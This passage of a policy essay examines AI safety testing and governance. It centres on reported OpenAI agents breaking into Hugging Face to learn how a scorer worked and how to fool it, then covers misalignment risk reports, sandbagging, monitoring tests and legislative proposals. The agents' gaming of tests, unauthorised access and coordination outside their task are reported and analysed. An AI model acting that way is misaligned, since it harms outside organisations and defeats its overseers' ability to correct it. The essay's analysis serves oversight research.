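OpenAI first said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them, so they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, and the agents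 could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was a piece of scoring software. The investigators found that hundreds of agents pursued a narrow goal, passing a test, with great persistence and little regard for what OpenAI wanted, but they did not describe a plot to gain power.

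Whether this counts as misalignment depends partly on the definition. Khlaaf blamed poor task parameters, and the fact that the tasks were impossible supports her view. But the agents broke into another company to find out how they would be graded, which people given an impossible task would not usually do. Since misalignment covers unintended actions as well as unintended aims, the agents were misaligned whether or not they had lasting aims of their own. It is harder to call the event a loss of control, because OpenAI eventually shut the main model down. For several days, though, nobody at the company could correct the agents because nobody knew what they were doing.

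The finding about motive is fairly strong as an account of what the agents wrote. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data. The finding is much weaker as an explanation of why the models behaved this way. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, which excluded its safeguards and the later compromise of its own systems. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. Because there was so much text, the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of it, and they said these agents were often unreliable.

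Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the online forum LessWrong objected to these terms. One quoted the investigators' statement that they could not query the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its own researchers too. Without access, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test with a small change, such as removing the impossible tasks, to see whether the behaviour went away. That experiment would have helped determine how much the task caused the behaviour.

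### Which tests would have given warning

A biological test would have given no warning of the break-in. A cyber test would have shown that the models had the skill for it, but OpenAI was already measuring that skill. If CAISI had run the same benchmark, it would have duplicated OpenAI's score and might have had an incident like the British one.

Government testers would also have had trouble getting to the right model in time. The process that President Trump ordered in June depends on a planned release, but the model that did most of the damage was for internal use. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, twelve days before OpenAI launched the agents, but that model accounted for a small share of the activity.

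A propensity test with impossible tasks would have had a better chance, because agents that believed their task had no permitted solution were prominent in both the British and the American incidents. A tester could mix solvable and unsolvable tasks, leave a forbidden route open inside a sealed system, and count how often each model takes it. But testing one agent at a time would have missed the most alarming part, which was that the agents worked together to reach milestones they could not have reached alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Catching that would require a large group of agents on a shared system, which costs more and is more dangerous if containment fails.

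Records of earlier incidents might have been the easiest warning to obtain. Greenblatt noted that OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Other companies had seen related behaviour. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the misalignment risk from agents working inside their own companies, and METR documented dozens of incidents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) ranked incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and by how deceptive it had been.

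An official with those records would have known that agents sometimes cheat and overstep, but it is much easier to see in hindsight that this would lead 700 agents to attack another company. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the event "a major warning shot" in a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If someone who studies such behaviour professionally did not expect the attack, a government testing body might not have either.

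A test of the company's monitoring would not have required such a forecast. The tester makes an agent misbehave on purpose and sees whether the staff get an alert. According to METR, one of its employees did this at Anthropic for three weeks in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI found more, but METR published it in October, three months after the break-in. Since OpenAI had not noticed the attack, this kind of test would probably have helped most. It examines the company rather than the model, so it is neither a capability evaluation nor a propensity evaluation.

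### How well a company can rule misalignment out

Anthropic has published the most detailed attempt by a developer to show that its models' misalignment is not dangerous. Its August 2026 report covers February to July, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
2. The faults that Anthropic knows about would do little harm.
3. A severe fault that affects the models' behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely.
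4. A severe fault that appears only in certain situations is harder to exclude, but the expected harm from it is low.
5. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from whatever remains.

For the third step, Anthropic relied on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models badly, a review of its training methods, and tests of the models themselves. It admitted that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. It also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

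Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

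Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it redacted nothing. This counts in its favour, since a company that wanted to hide criticism would presumably have used those rights.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. In March 2026, it again agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. But METR (2026) found parts of the supporting argument weak and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. Across a year of reviews,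 the reassuring evidence was mostly that the models' abilities were still limited.

Anthropic's search of its own records for incidents shows a strength and a weakness of company evidence. In July 2026, its staff scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff found while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. No government body could easily do a search on that scale, but without the outside review Anthropic might not have discovered the gap in its first scan.

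When a nonprofit reviews an AI company, the public still needs the company's permission to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually wide access, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help rival developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, particularly for a company worried about a race. CAISI would not necessarily do better, since its access also depends on voluntary agreements. For its review to carry more weight than METR's, it would need a legal right to the evidence or a developer willing to share it.

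### The case for leaving misalignment out

None of the companies explained in 2025 why its reply did not propose tests for misalignment. The best explanation on their behalf begins with how hard the results would have been to interpret. A government test at that time would have consisted largely of staged scenes like the British share-trading experiment. A model might have behaved well because it recognised the test, or badly because it treated the scene as fiction. The problem persisted after the follow-up studies of October 2026, when, according to XenoSpectrum, the UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved them or because they had noticed they were being evaluated.

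An official pass could therefore have been worse than no test, because people would have trusted it more than a company's own claim. This is a good reason not to make a propensity score a condition of release, but it does little to justify keeping government scientists away from the subject. The early studies of biological uplift were also weak, and the companies still wanted governments to work on biology.

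The companies could also say that they were doing the work themselves, with access to training records and transcripts that no government had. OpenAI had tested o1 for deception before release. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October with METR's review, was the company's first full assessment of misalignment risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic's safety policy had until then mainly addressed misuse by people. Anthropic had given the government the fullest advice on testing of any developer in March, yet it was still building its own method for this risk seven months later, which supports the argument that the science is immature.

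But self-testing has the same weakness for misalignment as it has for weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called its cyber incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The explanation had some merit, because the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. An agent that attacks what it believes is a practice target is less worrying than one that knows the target is real. But the explanation also suited the company, which is a reason for someone else to check it.

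The companies' best argument is that cyber tests already measure abilities a misaligned model would need, since a model that is bad at breaking into systems cannot do much damage that way. In a single run, the chance of serious harm is roughly the chance that the model tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If a model tried once in 1,000 runs and one attempt in a million succeeded, serious harm would follow once in a billion runs. METR's reviewers reasoned similarly when they agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models' abilities were limited. In 2025, then, a government that ran good cyber tests was collecting some of the best evidence available about loss of control, whether or not it used the term.

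The same arithmetic shows that the argument fails once the model is capable enough. If the model improves until one attempt in ten succeeds, it causes serious harm once in 10,000 runs. That is 100,000 times as often as before, even though its tendencies haven't changed. Safety then depends on how rarely the model attempts harm and how reliably people stop it, and a cyber test measures neither. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that some models had already made much of this improvement by July 2026.

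A second difficulty is that a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and its scores would then be unreliable. Anthropic treated sandbagging as a separate threat in its risk report. A testing body that measures only capabilities has to assume that models are not sandbagging, usually without checking. Cyber tests also cover only some of the abilities a misaligned model might use. METR's 2025 list included automated AI research and control subversion because those abilities can make a model dangerous too.

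Finally, the companies could point out that loss of control is a national-security risk, so a body that tests for such risks was always free to examine it. President Biden's 2024 memorandum listed "system autonomy" alongside cyber and biological threats, and the British government made a similar choice. The companies' lists of risks were open-ended, and Anthropic had asked for a study of control over highly agentic models. An attack on a company's servers is also a security incident whether a person or a model started it.

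This is right about what the words mean, but CAISI's mandate and published tests followed the examples and left out loss of control. The companies could include the subject and keep their focus on national security just by adding loss of control to their examples, as some did in 2026.

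## Company proposals in 2026 to test for loss of control

Almost fifteen months after its reply to the White House, OpenAI asked for a much broader set of tests in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint is dated 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its list of risks includes loss of control, misalignment and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. Google and Anthropic published plans in the same month. Anthropic's plan included loss of control, but Google's did not. Only Anthropic proposed letting the government stop a release.

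### OpenAI's requests in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Lehane had offered voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws. OpenAI changed most of those terms in the blueprint.

| Subject | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Cyber and CBRN, as examples | Cyber, CBRN, loss of control, misalignment, progress towards recursive self-improvement |
| Government testing | "Purely voluntary" | Compulsory before public release for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
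| Power over a release | None proposed | CAISI recommends changes but cannot block; if it is late, the developer may release |
| Publication | Strong protection for company information | Developers publish CAISI's findings and their response |
| State laws | Preemption of rules on frontier model security, for companies that take part | Preemption of laws on "the same frontier safety risks" |
| Legal liability | Protection for companies that take part | Liability for severe harms, with no "blanket safe harbors" |
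| Bias and social harm | Not among the risks to test | Not among the risks to test; youth protection left to the states |

OpenAI lengthened the list of risks but did not clearly ask the government to test for the new ones. Companies would have to evaluate their own models for all five risks. CAISI would assess a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk remaining in the finished system, but OpenAI did not specify which risks these assessments should cover. They could reasonably include loss of control, because OpenAI named it among the dangers the framework should reduce. But when OpenAI asked other agencies to lend CAISI staff and data, it mentioned only cyber, CBRN and "other national security domains".

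Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had similar priorities when he met members of Congress that week. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, he wanted the Commerce Department to have more money for testing and more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also urged Congress not to require government approval before a release.

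OpenAI proposed a clearer role for CAISI on recursive self-improvement. CAISI would develop ways to measure it, developers would share their own measurements, and private assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. The assessors would also examine the models companies use internally and how well they are monitored. This would cover internal use, which a test before public release misses.

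The deadline could seriously weaken the compulsory test, because several companies often release models within weeks of each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that CAISI can test two models at a time, each test takes 30 days, and the law allows 45 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two on day 30 and is halfway through the next two at the deadline. Three of the five models could go on sale without a finished evaluation.

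### Google's industry regulator

Google stayed closest to the 2025 list. In June it proposed a private regulator for frontier AI, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) compares the regulator to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. The regulator would set benchmarks for cyber and CBRN capabilities, but Google did not ask it to test for loss of control or misalignment.

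At first, a company might have to join if it trained a model using 10^26 floating-point operations. Later, the threshold would depend on the same two risks, namely whether the model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or CBRN weapons.

Google proposed starting with annual audits of whether a company had followed its own published safety framework. Auditors would report to the regulator in confidence. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once there were standards for judging them. A company whose framework ignored misalignment could therefore pass an early audit without testing for it. Google cited as examples existing bodies that it said enforce binding rules on their members, but it did not say whether the new regulator could stop a release.

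For social harms, Google still relied mainly on existing law. It also wanted federal rules requiring chatbots to direct people who mention self-harm to crisis services, and rules against encouraging emotional dependency in children or using game-like rewards with them. It supported compulsory watermarks for AI-generated media and "meaningful human oversight" of critical employment decisions. It did not propose testing whether a model treats job applicants equally.

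### Anthropic's power to block

In a plan published on 10 June, Anthropic (2026) proposed compulsory tests for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research and development. It left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI and Google had kept, so its list was not broader than theirs in every respect.

The rules would apply to a developer that trained models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would work roughly like this:

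1. The developer tests its models for the four risks and publishes a risk report at least every six months. The report also covers any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones on sale.
2. An independent evaluator sees the unredacted report, gets access to the most capable models and publishes a review.
3. A government agency checks whether the developer and evaluator did this properly, and whether either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe.
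4. If there is a problem, the agency can seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes it. In extreme cases it can seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic presented the last two steps as options for lawmakers. It also suggested limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court, or letting it act only on the published findings, not its own view of the risk. Under the second limit, the government would have to be the official evaluator to use its own tests to stop a model. Anthropic hoped an agency would eventually be able to do that job.

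In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the plan, Amodei compared the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. He wrote that models should be tested and audited, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described this as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

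| Question | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is loss of control a named risk? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who checks the developer's work? | CAISI and certified private assessors | Private auditors, under an industry-funded regulator | Independent evaluators, or eventually a government agency |
| Is the check compulsory? | Yes, once CAISI is ready | The regulator's rules would bind its members | Yes, within six months of the law |
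| Can anyone stop a release? | No | Not stated | Yes, the government or a court |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress preempts those on the same frontier risks | Federal government leads on national security | Preemption only after a strong federal law, and only for the functions it covers |

Of these plans, Anthropic's would give a finding about loss of control the most practical effect. If an evaluator found that a model was likely to escape its developer's control, Anthropic's plan would let the government act on that finding. OpenAI's would require publication of a CAISI finding but let the developer decide whether to release the model. The difference would matter less for a minor fault that the developer was willing to fix.

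### Objections to OpenAI's blueprint

Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined OpenAI's blueprint of the same title provision by provision. Khan called the decision to limit "safety" to catastrophic risks the blueprint's most consequential framing choice. It left out privacy, discrimination, fraud and other consumer harms, which most AI regulation addresses and which create continuing costs for a company that sells products. Khan found the choice defensible, because the risks it covers are the ones that could cause a catastrophe, but also convenient for OpenAI.

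Khan also pointed out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. A duty to monitor something cannot bind a company until a regulator can tell whether the company has complied. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the measures with the companies it would be measuring. Some cooperation is unavoidable because those companies have much of the expertise, but Khan warned that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Khan recommended publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

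This is a fair objection to making loss of control part of a legal test now, but a weaker reason to leave the subject out, because researchers will not develop better measures without funding. OpenAI accepted part of the objection by asking for CAISI's duties to grow gradually, along with its staff and funding.

Khan considered the compulsory test closer to "advisory" because CAISI could not withhold permission. The developer would face only publicity beforehand and liability afterwards. Khan thought this workable for most risks but not for the worst, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension if it needed more time, instead of granting permission automatically.

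OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws once a comprehensive federal framework was "in place", but the compulsory tests would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise. Congress could therefore override state laws years before the federal tests began. California would then lose SB 53, which was already in force and requires the largest developers to be open about their safety practices. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the tests had started.

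Zvi Mowshowitz was more favourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, wrote that the document far exceeded his expectations and could be the starting point for a deal worth considering. He particularly liked giving the work to CAISI, a civilian body, instead of the NSA. But he had five worries:

- Fines of a million dollars would not make companies comply.
- Federal officials might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively.
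- Congress might weaken rules that the states had already weakened to get them passed.
- Broad preemption might stop states from acting on frontier risks even if Congress never acted again.
- People might believe that the law had solved the problem.

He was less troubled than Khan that CAISI could not block a release. If a test gave alarming enough results, he expected the president and the security agencies to intervene with or without specific authority, and the leading companies to cooperate. The government had earlier used its powers to make Anthropic suspend a model, which gives his view some support. But that case concerned cyber skills, which officials already treated as a security threat. They might be slower to act on a test showing that a model sometimes ignored its instructions, since experts would probably disagree about what the result meant.

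### OpenAI's September request

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about five weeks after OpenAI published its blueprint. OpenAI had asked in the blueprint for mandatory reports on incidents "involving deployed models", a requirement that might not have covered an attack carried out mostly by an unreleased model.

OpenAI then asked for rules that would apply earlier. Goryachev reported that on 22 August OpenAI asked California to add monitoring during training and evaluation to SB 53, citing the break-in as a reason. The company had opposed the law before it passed. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that national law should require developers to monitor their models for misalignment and show that they had effective safeguards.

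Lehane wrote that misalignment does not require malicious intent, so his definition covers the Hugging Face attack. He also asked that AI companies be required to promptly notify affected organisations when a model gets around their security during development or evaluation and reaches protected systems or data. This requirement would have applied to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI could have notified Hugging Face only after discovering the attack, so the duty to monitor matters more.

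On OpenAI's own page, Lehane said the company had introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before using the model more widely inside the company. He did not ask Congress to require the same of other developers, and he asked companies, not CAISI, to do the monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* nonetheless included alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's demands for legislation.

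Anthropic's June plan had a similar gap. Under it, developers would have to report a loss of control that caused death or injury, or a model that deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents are not known to have injured anyone, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The plan would have covered the break-in only if someone judged the harm to be catastrophic. A lower threshold would cover such incidents but cause more false alarms.

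### Why the companies' requests changed

Amodei gave the fullest explanation. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and that early rules might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic asked for transparency first. He believed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, had since proved that AI was a strategically important tool. This fits Anthropic's 2025 reply, which had made compulsory testing conditional on evidence of critical risks.

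But Mythos was mainly evidence about cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that biological risks might soon follow and that serious "AI autonomy risks" might not be far behind. The new evidence therefore better explains why Anthropic wanted compulsory testing than why it added loss of control. OpenAI's reason was more directly related to loss of control. It reported early signs of recursive self-improvement, and people may find it harder to stay in control of models that help build their own successors.

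The Hugging Face break-in probably explains much of what OpenAI added in August and September, because the new requests match the incident so closely. Shah's Reuters report, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, also linked the September request to OpenAI's rogue agents. The break-in came too late to explain the June plans, but the company may have had earlier warnings. In a letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted an employee who contrasted how the attack looked from outside with "related incidents" inside the company. Whether those incidents influenced the blueprint is unknown.

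State laws gave OpenAI another reason to add loss of control to its list of risks. It wanted Congress to preempt state laws that covered the same risks as the federal framework. If the framework covered only cyber and CBRN risks, states could still regulate loss of control. In July, Lehane (2026) warned states against "mission creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and argued that federal experts should handle highly technical reviews.

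In September, however, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, AI auditors, young people's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It said it wanted states to pass similar laws that Congress could later adopt.

Some critics suspected a commercial motive. The Next Web observed that a well-resourced developer already did everything on OpenAI's September list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to do it. OpenAI anticipated this objection by limiting its proposals to the few companies at the frontier, and Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups. A start-up would lose this protection as it grew, and Khan compared the requirements to a tollbooth that it would reach just as it caught up with the leaders. The requirements would give incumbents a real advantage, but a list that covered only cyber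 and CBRN could have given them the same one, so a commercial motive does little to explain why they added loss of control.

A wish to shape expected legislation explains the timing better. Members of Congress released a major bill for comment two days after OpenAI's blueprint, following months of negotiation. A company that expected mandatory rules had good reason to propose a version it could accept, particularly one that could not block its releases. Khan warned that Congress might be tempted to adopt a ready-made plan without weighing the alternatives.

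Google faced the same state laws and Congress, and it knew about the advances in cyber and biology, yet it left loss of control out of its plan. So none of these pressures was enough on its own to make a company include it. The most plausible explanation is that expected legislation prompted all the plans, and that OpenAI and Anthropic added loss of control partly because they took AI-driven research more seriously as a near-term danger than Google did. OpenAI's interest in broad preemption may have been another reason. Internal drafts could show which reason came first.

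### How Congress responded

The bill of 4 June was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, and Trahan wrote that Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her to back the bill.

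The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main duties as transparency, reports on critical safety incidents, whistleblower protection and checks by independent verification organisations. According to Khan, the draft implied roughly $100 million a year in funding for CAISI. In July, Lehane called the draft a productive step and said many of its provisions were "worthy of support".

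The draft would largely leave AI deployment and consumer uses to the states, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A law like Colorado's, which covers AI in decisions about jobs and loans, would therefore probably survive. The companies also wanted the federal government to handle frontier risks and others to handle most social harms.

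Pressure for stricter rules grew after the summer's incidents. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill. Blumenthal told OpenAI that its "stunning failure" showed the need for compulsory independent audits. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups called for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations, including before companies use models internally. They opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Their minimum requirements concerned catastrophic risks and did not mention discrimination either.

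In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on superintelligence, and Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the letter calls for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to the growing cyber threats from AI.

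Cantwell also published six principles on 7 October. The Senate Commerce Committee wrote in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) that they were meant to address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", a broader aim than OpenAI or Anthropic had set for frontier rules. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that she wanted mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Continuous testing would work better for loss of control than a single test before release, because a model's behaviour can change when its developer gives it new tools or longer tasks.
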